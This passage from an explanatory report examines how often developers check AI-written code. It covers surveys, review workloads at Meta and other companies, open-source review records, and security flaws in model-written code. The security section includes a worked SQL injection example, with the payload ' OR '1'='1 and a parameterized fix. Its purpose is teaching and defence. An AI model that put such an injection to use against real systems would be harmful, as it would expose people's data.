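Sonar reports this as only 48% always checking their code, which is fair because the statement said "always". The other 52% includes developers who "somewhat agree" that they always check, which most likely means they usually do, and developers who disagreed, which means only that they don't check every time. In the same survey, 95% said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% called that effort moderate or substantial, so the share who never check is probably very small.

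Several news outlets blurred the difference between sometimes skipping the check and never checking. ITPro wrote that developers were "failing to take steps to verify" AI code and that fewer than half review it before committing. It also reported that 72% of developers use AI every day, but that figure covers only developers who have already tried it. TechRadar claimed in the headline of *Devs don't trust AI code* that many developers admit they don't check it, although the article correctly gave 48% as the share who always do. The difference matters for managers because a team whose members only sometimes skip the check may need a rule about which changes can go without one, rather than a way to get developers checking at all.

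Sonar also reported that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI code to be functionally correct. That figure includes people who somewhat agreed that they trust it, because it counts everyone except the 4% who completely agreed. BetaNews' *Developers don’t trust AI-generated code* dropped the word "fully" and reported that 96% do not trust the code. It is also unclear what result would be good, because many careful programmers would hesitate to agree completely that their own code is correct.

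Even the 48% is hard to interpret, because the statement does not define checking. One developer may mean reading every line, and another may mean running the program once to see whether it works, which could include vibe coding as Karpathy described it. Professionals also know they are supposed to say they check, which probably pushes the figure up.

The words "before committing" in Sonar's statement make checking look less common than it is. Some developers commit to their own branch every few minutes and read the whole diff just before they open a pull request, so they could truthfully disagree with the statement even though they check their code properly. Another 15% of the sample only managed developers and wrote no code themselves, so it is unclear what their answers about "my" code describe. It would be better to ask developers what share of the AI-written lines in their last pull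 request they had read before opening it.

Sonar also asked whether AI had changed how strictly organisations review code. About a third of respondents said their organisation had become more rigorous about code quality (36%), security (37%) or compliance (32%), and roughly another third were still working out what to change. When comparing AI code with a colleague's, 38% of respondents said the AI code took more effort to review and 27% said it took less. ITPro gave this extra effort as a reason people skip the check, but Sonar asked about effort and checking in separate questions and did not establish that people who found review harder did less of it.

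### A year later

Sonar's next edition, *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, came out in late 2026 and reported that AI writes 65% of committed code and that 76% of developers cannot verify it fast enough. The earlier 48% concerned how often developers check, while the 76% concerns whether they can keep up, so comparing the two does not show that checking has fallen sharply. A developer who reads every line but has a growing backlog would be in the 76%, and so would one who has given up and merges code unread.

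The complaint is plausible, and companies with different products report something similar. According to *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026), JetBrains' 2026 report on software delivery also describes teams under pressure from reviews. But when developers say they are short of time, they are giving an opinion about their workload, which doesn't show which checks they dropped, if any.

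Sonar sells code verification tools, so it benefits from the conclusion that verification is the bottleneck. In the last chapter of its 2026 report, Sonar recommends its product SonarQube and says that developers who don't use it are 80% more likely to report that AI made outages more frequent. The difference is three percentage points, 7% of non-users against 4% of users. Companies that pay for a code scanner probably also differ from others in many ways that affect outages. Sonar did publish the wording of its questions and the full spread of answers, so readers can correct the headlines themselves.

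### Understanding the code

Someone can check code without understanding it. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, according to *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026). The survey drew 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

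As with Sonar's 96%, the remaining 74% may include many people who were fairly confident, so they should not all be counted as failing to understand the code. Even with a perfectly random sample of this size, the 26% would have a margin of error of about four points either way, and people who answer a survey on AI code review are presumably more interested in the subject than most. The result does fit Bacchelli and Bird's finding that understanding a change is the hardest part of review. With AI-written code, the colleague who submitted the change may not be able to explain it either.

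The survey's finding about standards seems more important, because it concerns a fact of working life and depends less on how confident a person feels. Only 14% of respondents said their organisation had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A company with a clear policy that some teams ignore would not meet both conditions. A team without a separate AI standard may also hold all code to the same rules, whoever or whatever wrote it. Still, an engineer in most of these organisations would have trouble finding a settled answer on how closely to read an agent's work.

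Meanwhile, 47% said that their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents had written, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit benefits from both findings. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that review is "the only gate left" now that anyone can turn an idea into code. An organisation can rely on an AI reviewer and still require human approval, so the 47% figure does not show that people had left those reviews entirely to AI.

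### How far to believe self-reports

Nearly all of these figures are self-reported, and developers can badly misjudge their own work with AI. In the best-known example, a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which of 246 tasks experienced developers could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Dubach calls this 39-point gap the central result.

The slowdown is now in the past, and Dubach reports that METR's later estimates could not reliably establish how much developers gain today. Such trials have also become harder to run well because they need developers who will do a good part of their work without AI. Where nine in ten colleagues use it, those who agree may no longer be typical.

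The gap between how much time developers think AI saves and how much it does save is likely to last longer than the slowdown, because it came from people and not from the tools. To judge the time saved, developers have to imagine doing the same task without AI, and they may remember an easy session as a quick one. Their own estimates therefore can't establish how much they gained, which is a good reason to doubt the average productivity gain of 35% that developers reported to Sonar a few months later, although some of them may have gained that much.

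It is less clear whether METR's result should also cast doubt on reports of checking. Developers can report checking from memory, without having to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. But checking varies from one change to the next, and asking what they "always" do invites a flattering answer. Developers in METR's trial rejected 56% of the AI's suggestions, according to Dubach, so they evidently looked at much of what it produced. They were experienced, though, knew they were in a study, and used assistants that offered smaller pieces of code than today's agents do.

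Records of real projects don't depend on developers' memories, but they have gaps, so they are best used together with surveys. GitHub shows who opened a pull request, who approved it and how long that took, but not whether the person read the diff. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who invoked the agent was often the only person to look at its pull request, but they based this on visible actions such as comments and merges. A developer who read the code carefully can leave the same record as one who only glanced at it. A short gap between opening and merging suggests a cursory review, especially for a large change, but the developer may have read all the code before opening the pull request.

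### What "share of code written by AI" means

The share of code that AI writes is the most quoted measure of reliance and probably the least consistent. Cross, citing JetBrains' 2026 survey, puts it at 47% of new code. Sonar's respondents put it at 42% in October 2025, and the figure in the next edition of Sonar's survey was 65%. Coinbase's own figure was about 40%. These figures come from different populations and times, and they do not all measure the same thing.

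Suppose an assistant drafts 100 of the 150 lines in the password-reset form from earlier. The developer writes the other 50 and rewrites 40 of the assistant's lines. If AI-written code means lines left as the model produced them, the share is 60 out of 150, or 40%. If it means any line the model drafted, the share is 67%. If it means every line in a change where AI took part, the share is 100%.

Sonar's 42% is based on a broad definition, since Sonar asked developers what percentage of the code they had committed was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools". A developer could reasonably count all 100 drafted lines under that wording, and perhaps some they typed themselves after the assistant explained how. The description of the 2027 edition says that AI "writes" 65% of committed code. That verb is too strong if Sonar kept its old question, and if it changed the question, the rise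 from 42% to 65% is partly due to the new definition. Cross's article in one place describes the 47% as "fully AI-generated", a much narrower category, so JetBrains' lower figure could reflect as much reliance on AI as Sonar's higher one.

The share of code written by AI also depends on whether a company divides by all the lines its developers add or only by those that reach the shared code. Agents often write code, fail a test and start again, and the discarded attempts would raise the first share but not the second. Lines are also a poor unit, because tests and configuration files are long and easy to generate, while ten lines that decide who may open an account can take a person all day.

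Survey figures and company logs can also differ because of how they are averaged. Suppose one developer commits 900 lines, 80% of them from AI, and another commits 100 lines, 20% from AI. Averaging the two developers' survey answers gives 50%, while counting the lines gives 74%. If heavy AI users also produce more code, which seems likely, surveys will give lower figures than company logs even when everyone answers accurately. Surveying only AI users, as Sonar did, has the opposite effect and raises the figure, because it leaves out developers whose share is zero.

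Sonar's often-repeated growth figures are weaker than they look because they all come from a single survey. Its chart shows the share of code that comes from AI rising from 6% in 2023 to 19% in 2024 and 42% in 2025, then to 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027. The 979 respondents answered in October 2025, recalling the earlier years and predicting the later ones. Few developers could say from memory what percentage of their code came from AI two years before. The newer edition reports 65%, the same figure respondents had predicted for 2027, so AI use may have grown faster than they expected, if both numbers measure the same thing.

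No version of this measure shows how much of the code went unread. The AI share for the password form would be 40% whether the developer read all 60 surviving lines or none of them. Rewriting the other 40 lines is better evidence of attention, because it is difficult to rewrite code without reading it, but it also lowers the AI share.

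## What happens to review when AI multiplies the amount of code?

When AI multiplies the amount of code, people review more changes than before, but the volume of code grows faster than the amount they review, so they read a smaller share of it carefully. According to surveys, review is already the bottleneck, and records from large companies and public projects show some of the ways reviewers have responded.

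### Three times as many lines at Meta

The clearest figures on growth come from Meta, the owner of Facebook. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines of code in each change merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. Each developer also submitted 51% more changes a month, and coding agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper does not give the size of the fall. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

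Together, the two increases roughly triple the code each developer produces, since 2.06 times 1.51 is about 3.1. Before language models, Sadowski and colleagues recorded that developers at Google spent 3.2 hours a week on review. At the same reading speed, a developer would need almost ten hours a week to review 3.1 times as many lines.

This calculation assumes that the team stays the same size, reads every line and gets no help from better tools. It also assumes that Meta's two percentages describe the same changes, which they may not, because one covers only changes that people merged. The weakest assumption is probably that reviewers read at a constant speed. Part of a review is working out what a change is for, which may take as long for 50 lines as for 100. If that took up half of the team's 25 hours, the new total would be about 58 hours, and if it took up all of them, 38. But each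 line of a very large change can be harder to follow than each line of a small one, which would push the total above 78.

Even the lowest of these estimates is a 50% increase in reviewing time. Meta responded by letting software approve and merge some low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues helped build that system, so they had a reason to stress the backlog, but other companies describe the same pressure. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati at the business software company Salesforce, reports that the amount of code there grew by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. The median change at Google a decade earlier had 24 lines.

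### A company that ordered output to double

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

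AI may not explain the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who took up AI with coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was that AI raised output by 46%. Whatever the cause, reviewers had to deal with all the extra work.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

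These percentages could suggest that reviewers were doing less, but they were doing more. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 in April 2026. People reviewed roughly 89 of the first 100 and 211 of the later 310, and they commented on 39 and 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. (The dates behind these shares do not match exactly, so the counts are approximate.)

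Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. Reviewers with time to read the extra changes carefully would presumably have commented on some of them, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading, especially of a small change.

The shortage of reviewers seems to have affected AI-written and human-written code alike. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that those the company had labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the rest to get a human review. The AI-labelled changes also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, so reviewers were not approving AI-written code more readily than other code.

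Overall delivery got faster in 2026, mainly because fewer changes waited for a careful human review. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and that figure later fell. Among pull requests that a person had commented on, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

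### What reverts can show

The share of the company's pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, even though less human review could let more faulty changes through. Teams tend to quickly revert changes that visibly break the product, so this is good evidence against a sudden, large increase in such changes.

The revert rate is much weaker evidence about quality in general. People revert a change only after they notice a problem serious enough to undo all of it. If the password-reset page reveals which email addresses have accounts, nothing breaks, and an attacker may be the first to notice. If the reset email contains a wrong link, the developer will probably correct it in a new change instead of reverting the old one. Code that works but duplicates the shop's existing code may stay for years.

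With 3.1 times as many pull requests, even a constant share of reverts would mean about three times as many reverts for the company's teams and customers to deal with. He and colleagues did find that AI-labelled pull requests were less likely than others to be reverts. But this measures how often people use AI to undo a change, and doesn't show how often they undo changes that AI wrote.

At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. AI-written code may have introduced more bugs, or developers may have finally had time to fix old ones. The researchers couldn't determine which without access to the bug tracker, but they did check what developers worked on in the week after merging an AI-labelled change. Developers were 5.3 percentage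 points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than with bug fixes in particular.

Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable for AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and most of the gain came in newer repositories, where the code is probably easier for agents and reviewers to understand.

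### Fewer comments per line in open-source AI projects

Public projects provide a second set of records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes making AI researchers show that they understand their own work. To support the proposal, Bodkin and colleagues measured review in 2,135 public repositories of AI developers, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI pull requests by the traces that tools leave, such as a credit line in a commit. Many tools leave none, so the "non-AI" group also contains a good deal of AI-written code.

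People reviewed about 80% of the merged non-AI pull requests throughout. The rate for AI pull requests was usually lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap ranged from 1.4 points in December 2025 to 17.9 in February 2026. The 8.1-point figure comes from pooling all pull requests, which gives most weight to the projects that merge the most. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted projects by their number of regular contributors, the gap vanished. So a limited number of busy projects probably account for the gap, and in a typical contributor's project, people were about as likely to review AI-written changes as any others.

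A much larger gap separates ordinary developers from 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. These accounts produced 4.7% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. People reviewed about half of their changes at the start of that period and only 20% by June 2026. The published counts for all accounts, added together, show that the share of merged pull requests with a human review fell from 76% to 69%. Without the fleet operators, it fell only from 77.4% to 76.9%, so almost all of the decline comes from them. Part of the decline reflects new projects entering the sample, because in projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of the fleet operators' changes in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume alone and did not check how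 much of its code AI had written.

The number of comments reviewers left per line of code changed far more than how often they reviewed. In early 2024, human reviewers left about 4 comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 36% of that number on AI pull requests and 46% on others.

### Bigger changes, easier changes or AI reviewers?

Fewer comments per line could mean that reviewers are paying less attention, but there are at least three other explanations. The simplest is that pull requests have grown. If a reviewer leaves one comment on a 300-line change and one on a 600-line change, the larger change has half as many comments per line, even though the reviewer wrote just as much.

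The counts that Bodkin and colleagues published make it possible to check this:

| Human-reviewed pull requests | Lines each | Human comments each | Comments per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, much less than comments per line. Longer pull requests account for roughly two thirds of the fall in comments per line in the non-AI group and three quarters in the AI group. Reviewers wrote as many comments on an AI pull request as on any other, and AI pull requests have fewer comments per line only because they are longer.

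This makes the headline figures less alarming but does not remove the concern. A change with twice as many lines usually contains more that could be wrong, so one would expect more comments on it, but reviewers left fewer. How much more could be wrong depends on what the lines are. Bodkin and colleagues included generated files and copied libraries in their counts, and few reviewers would read those closely anyway.

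The changes may also have become easier to review. He and colleagues found little sign of that at their company, where pull requests grew and the mix shifted from routine work towards features and bug fixes. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' work through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, they approved 14.5 percentage points more of the agents' pull requests and wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. The median size of the changes stayed flat, and approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same period. The paper attributes the pattern to habit under a growing workload.

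However, the size of a change is a poor measure of its difficulty. A reviewer who has worked with an agent for months may have learned which tasks it does well and assign it only those, in which case a higher approval rate would be reasonable. Approval records look much the same whether reviewers are careless or have good reason to trust the agent, so telling the two apart would require planting known flaws or re-examining approved changes.

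The third possible explanation is that AI reviewers now make many of the comments that people used to make. If a tool has already pointed out a missing test, the human reviewer doesn't need to. Bodkin and colleagues counted only human comments, so their figures cannot rule this out. It also fits the company He and colleagues studied, where bots wrote about half of all comments. But AI reviewers can also add work for people. After projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers had about 14% more comments per pull request to deal with, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

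In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined, however, human review of agent-written code became more common. More than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 only about 14% had none, the same as for human-written ones. Developers evidently came to treat agents' work more like other code. This is compatible with the fall in comments, because Agarwal and colleagues counted whether anyone reviewed a change, and a reviewer may say very little. Together, the two trends suggest that in public projects a person still looks at most changes but comments less on each. At the company with the doubling target, both the share of changes reviewed and the amount of commenting fell.

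### From lines of code to design

Records cannot show what reviewers were thinking about. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. Most of the 24 were among the company's busiest reviewers. The researchers then surveyed a random sample of the company's active reviewers in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses, a 9% response rate. The median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review.

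Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This appears to be an improvement, since tools can now handle many of the readability problems and small defects that reviewers used to comment on. Some interviewees described it that way, and one expected that automating low-level review would make room for much richer discussion of design.

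Other reviewers had shifted their attention to design because they no longer had time for the rest. Oversized changes had become more common according to 60% of reviewers and less common according to 13%. For reviews that were less thorough than they wanted, the figures were 47% and 19%. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%, and respondents who used AI to review had no less trouble than those who did not. The 71% therefore includes both people who have stopped checking details because a tool does it reliably and people who have stopped because the queue is too long. The survey did not separate these groups, although the difference greatly affects how many errors get through.

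Reviewers are also getting to design questions later. Now that an agent can build a working version in minutes, some authors no longer discuss the plan before the code exists. Among respondents, 44% said authors discussed design with them in advance less than before, and 20% disagreed. A team loses little by throwing away code that took little effort to write, but the reviewer has to work out the design from hundreds of lines instead of a short description, and may hesitate to reject something that already runs.

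Some other benefits of review have also weakened. Most respondents (62%) agreed that reviews felt less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt they were just passing comments to the author's AI model. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase. One developer was reluctant to fully automate review because it was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

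### Authors who cannot explain their changes

Several interviewees complained about authors who did not take responsibility for their own changes. One reviewer would ask why something had not been done differently, and the author would answer that the AI had written it that way and they had left it. Another tried to coach an agent through an author who only relayed messages, and concluded that responsibility had moved from authors to reviewers. In the survey, 49% said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. About a quarter met such authors in at least half of their reviews.

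When authors do not understand their changes, reviewers also can no longer rely on an author's record to decide how closely to read, as they have always done. One interviewee said every pull request now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's, because reviewers could no longer assume that a trusted engineer had written or even read the code submitted under their name. A light reading can miss serious bugs. Another interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved one problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team realised only after merging it.

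The survey does not support every complaint, however. While 24% of respondents said code authors ignored their comments more often than before, 31% said this happened less often. More respondents also said that authors failing to respect their time had become rarer than said it had become more common. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees had a worse experience because they reviewed more and some worked on old code that AI handles badly. The burden may well fall mainly on such people, who are often the reviewers a company most needs. Open-source maintainers face a similar problem with contributions from strangers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 25.9% of the reviewers surveyed called low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a major problem, and others called them a minor one.

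Respondents also said, by 47% to 20%, that descriptions lacking the necessary context had become rarer. This is consistent with the finding about authors who cannot explain their changes, because a model can write a clear description of a change that its author has never read. A good description is now a much weaker sign that the author understood the code.

### What reviewers found useful

Newman and colleagues asked which remedies respondents had used or seen in use, and which two of those had helped most.

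| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change first, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Give reviewers more context on what the author intended | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Request a review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
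| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Block changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| Offer training or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |
| Hold meetings or send messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

These are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether the remedies reduced errors or delays. The last column also understates the value of rare remedies, since respondents could choose only from those they had used or seen. Only 18% had come across size limits, but more than half of that group evidently ranked them among the two most helpful. Oversized changes were the most common difficulty in the survey, yet surprisingly few teams block them. A limit lets a reviewer understand one part before starting the next, though it does not reduce the total amount of code.

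The two most popular remedies both return work to the author. This makes sense because the person who set the task knows its purpose and can tell faster than a stranger whether the code achieves it. But the first remedy lets authors review their own code with an AI tool, so an author could run the tool, have an agent fix whatever it reports, and submit code that no one has read. One engineering manager asked his team to run a review agent before opening a pull request, then ran the same check himself to see whether they had. He could tell from this that they had used the tool, but not that they understood the result.

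Developers also need time to check the code they submit, and some companies give them little reason to take it. One interviewee said they had to merge three pull requests a week. Another said colleagues in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

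## How often does AI-written code contain errors and security flaws?

Code from current AI models usually works, but on tasks that leave room for a security flaw it often contains one. In a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov, four leading models solved 83% to 95% of coding tasks correctly, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to test for. Checkmarx, which sells application security software, funded the study, though it says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

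These results cover functional errors and security flaws. A functional error makes a program do something its author didn't want, such as sending a password-reset email to the wrong customer. A security flaw lets an attacker misuse a program, even if the program otherwise works as intended.

### A flaw that passes an ordinary test

When a customer types an email address into the shop's password-reset form, the program has to find that customer in its database. A developer or a model might write this in Python:

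```python
email = request.form["email"]
db.execute(f"SELECT id FROM customers WHERE email = '{email}'")
```

The second line inserts the customer's input directly into a command in SQL, the language most databases use. If the customer types ana@example.com, the database looks for that address and returns one customer. But an attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark at the start ends the address early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. It now looks for customers whose address is blank or where 1 equals 1, and because 1 always equals 1, every customer matches. This is called SQL injection, and attackers can use it to read or change data they shouldn't have access to.

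The safe version is just as short:

```python
db.execute("SELECT id FROM customers WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

Here the database receives the command and the address separately, so it treats anything the customer types as text to look up.

A developer who tests the form with one real address and one unknown address will get the same results from both versions. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gives this as one reason that models learn to write working code faster than secure code, since secure and insecure versions produce the same output for typical inputs. The two versions of the form differ only when the input contains a quotation mark. (A customer called O'Brien might expose the problem by accident, because the apostrophe in o'brien@example.com would make the unsafe command fail.)

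### Three ways to measure flaws

Researchers measure flaws in AI-written code by giving models tasks designed to elicit them, by comparing human and AI versions of the same code, and by scanning real projects. The results differ so much between methods that a flaw rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

In a designed test, every task has a safe and an unsafe solution, and the researcher counts how often the model chooses the unsafe one. This is a good way to compare models, but it overstates how common flaws are in finished software, because much code never handles untrusted input and nobody reads or corrects the model's answers in these tests. If a model fails 44% of such tasks, but only one in ten of a team's functions could contain those flaws, the model would introduce them into about 4% of the team's functions before review. A designed test can also miss flaws,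 because researchers usually look only for the types they had in mind.

Matched comparisons show how often people make the same mistakes. A model writes a function that a person has already written, and the researcher runs the same scanner on both versions. This can make the model look worse than it is, because it gets one attempt and a short description, while the human version may have had years of corrections. It can also make the model look better than it is, because the original may have been in its training data.

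Scans of real projects come closest to measuring flaws in the AI-written code people actually use. They understate the flaws in the model's original output, because developers have already discarded or fixed some of it. Researchers also have to work out which code came from AI.

All of these methods rely mostly on scanners, which look for known patterns. Scanners raise false alarms and miss flaws they have no rule for. For instance, a scanner would probably not detect that the shop's reset links never expire.

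### Tests designed to invite flaws

The best-known early test is *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, which Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues released in 2021, soon after Copilot's launch. They gave Copilot programming tasks built around known types of weakness and found flaws in about 40% of the programs it wrote. People still quote the figure, although the model behind that version of Copilot is long obsolete. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) presents this study, a Stanford experiment on people using an assistant, and tests by the security company Veracode as three independent findings that 40% to 45% of AI-written code has a known flaw. The agreement means little, because each group chose its own tasks, and harder tasks would have produced a higher rate.

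Veracode has repeated its test since July 2025, so its results are the most useful series for tracking change. The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. Each model completes a function from a comment that does not mention security, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result. In the first edition, Veracode found flaws in 45% of cases across more than 100 models.

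Veracode sells scanners and a tool for repairing flaws, and its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) recommends its own products as the remedy. Veracode states in the same release that it tested raw models, not coding agents that can run checks and correct themselves. The test cannot support the claim in Veracode's spring update that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities when written without security guidance, because every one of the 80 tasks was designed to invite a security flaw.

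The latest edition came out on 29 October 2026. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, reports that the average pass rate rose from 56% to 62%, the first real improvement since the series began. The results by type of flaw, some of them from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), changed much less:

| Share of tasks without the flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
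|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average of these four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Average that Veracode reports | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Vonk noticed that the October averages do not match and found no explanation in what Veracode published. The earlier editions have the same problem. The last two rows should be equal if they cover the same models and each type of flaw has the same number of tasks. Veracode may have used different groups of models for the two rows, or undisclosed weights. The gain from July to October is about one percentage point when measured by type of flaw, instead of six. Veracode also tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so part of the rise may come from the choice of models.

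A model can avoid SQL injection by copying a familiar pattern, but avoiding the two types with low pass rates requires tracing where text came from and where it will end up. In cross-site scripting, if the shop's page repeated the typed address back to the customer without neutralising it, an attacker could make the page run a script. In log injection, if the shop logged each reset request, an attacker could add a line break to the address and forge an extra entry.

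Human programmers may also often forget to clean text before logging it, so without a human score on the same tasks, the 12.6% does not show that models are worse than people. The average of the four types also gives a forged log entry the same weight as a stolen customer database, so it is a poor measure of danger.

### The same functions written by people and by models

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compare AI-written code with human-written code, which Veracode's test does not do. They collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from about 34,000 public GitHub repositories. They had three models write each function from its description and opening line, then ran the same scanners on all four versions. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and the newer gpt-oss-20B for C. The table shows the share of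 functions with at least one warning.

| | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security warning, Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Security warning, Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Security warning, C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Other defect warning, Python | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Other defect warning, Java | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| Other defect warning, C | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |

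Most of the security rates are below 10%, well below the 45% in Veracode's first edition, because the code consists of ordinary functions, many of which offer no opportunity for a security flaw. The gap between people and models was widest in Java, where every model had at least twice the human rate. Most of DeepSeek's Java warnings concerned leftover debugging code and sensitive information written to logs. In Python, the OpenAI model's code had about six times as many command injection warnings as human code. Command injection resembles SQL injection but lets an attacker run commands on the computer itself.

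In C, the rates were close, and human code had the most high-severity warnings, with 13,565 compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models. Half of all security warnings on human C code concerned buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. The models made that mistake less often but wrote more race conditions, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. Qwen's low rate in C is misleading because 16% of its answers were empty or unreadable, so the scanner could not find flaws in them.

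Nearly half of the other defect warnings on human Python code concerned one habit, using parts of a program that its author had marked as internal, which experienced developers often do deliberately. The models' most typical fault was declaring an input and never using it. These warnings are not a count of functional errors, and Improta and colleagues had no practical way to test whether so many functions did what their descriptions said, so the study cannot show whether people or models made more such errors.

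The models' functions were also only about half as long as the human ones, so the result in C depends on whether warnings are counted per function or per line. Human C code drew more security warnings per function, with 58,061 in total against 48,222 for gpt-oss. But the human functions averaged 26 lines and gpt-oss's fewer than 15, so human code had about 8 warnings per thousand lines and the model's had about 12. Counting by function is fairer if both versions do the same job, but Improta and colleagues suspect that they often do not, because the models tend to leave out error handling and unusual cases.

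### AI-written code in real projects

The results were different for code that developers had kept and added to their own projects. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared about 44,000 functions, files and other pieces of probable AI-written code with human-written code of similar size from the same projects. The AI-written code had fewer warnings, 10.0 per thousand lines against 13.6 for the human-written code, and fewer passwords and other secrets written directly into it.

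About half of these warnings concerned unused or ineffective code, which is untidy but rarely dangerous. Overall, warnings that the scanner rated high-risk were equally common in both groups, at about 0.5 per thousand lines. But they were more common in AI-written code for C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and in human-written code for C++, Java and Python.

For Python, Java and C, the three languages both studies cover, Improta and colleagues found the reverse for serious flaws. The two groups used different scanners and models, and Mao and colleagues counted by line, which makes short AI-written functions in C look worse. In Python and Java, the most likely explanation is that developers rejected or repaired bad suggestions before adding them, though neither study tested this. Both groups conclude that security differences depend on the language, but they disagree on the direction, so neither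 study is a good basis for deciding which languages need less review.

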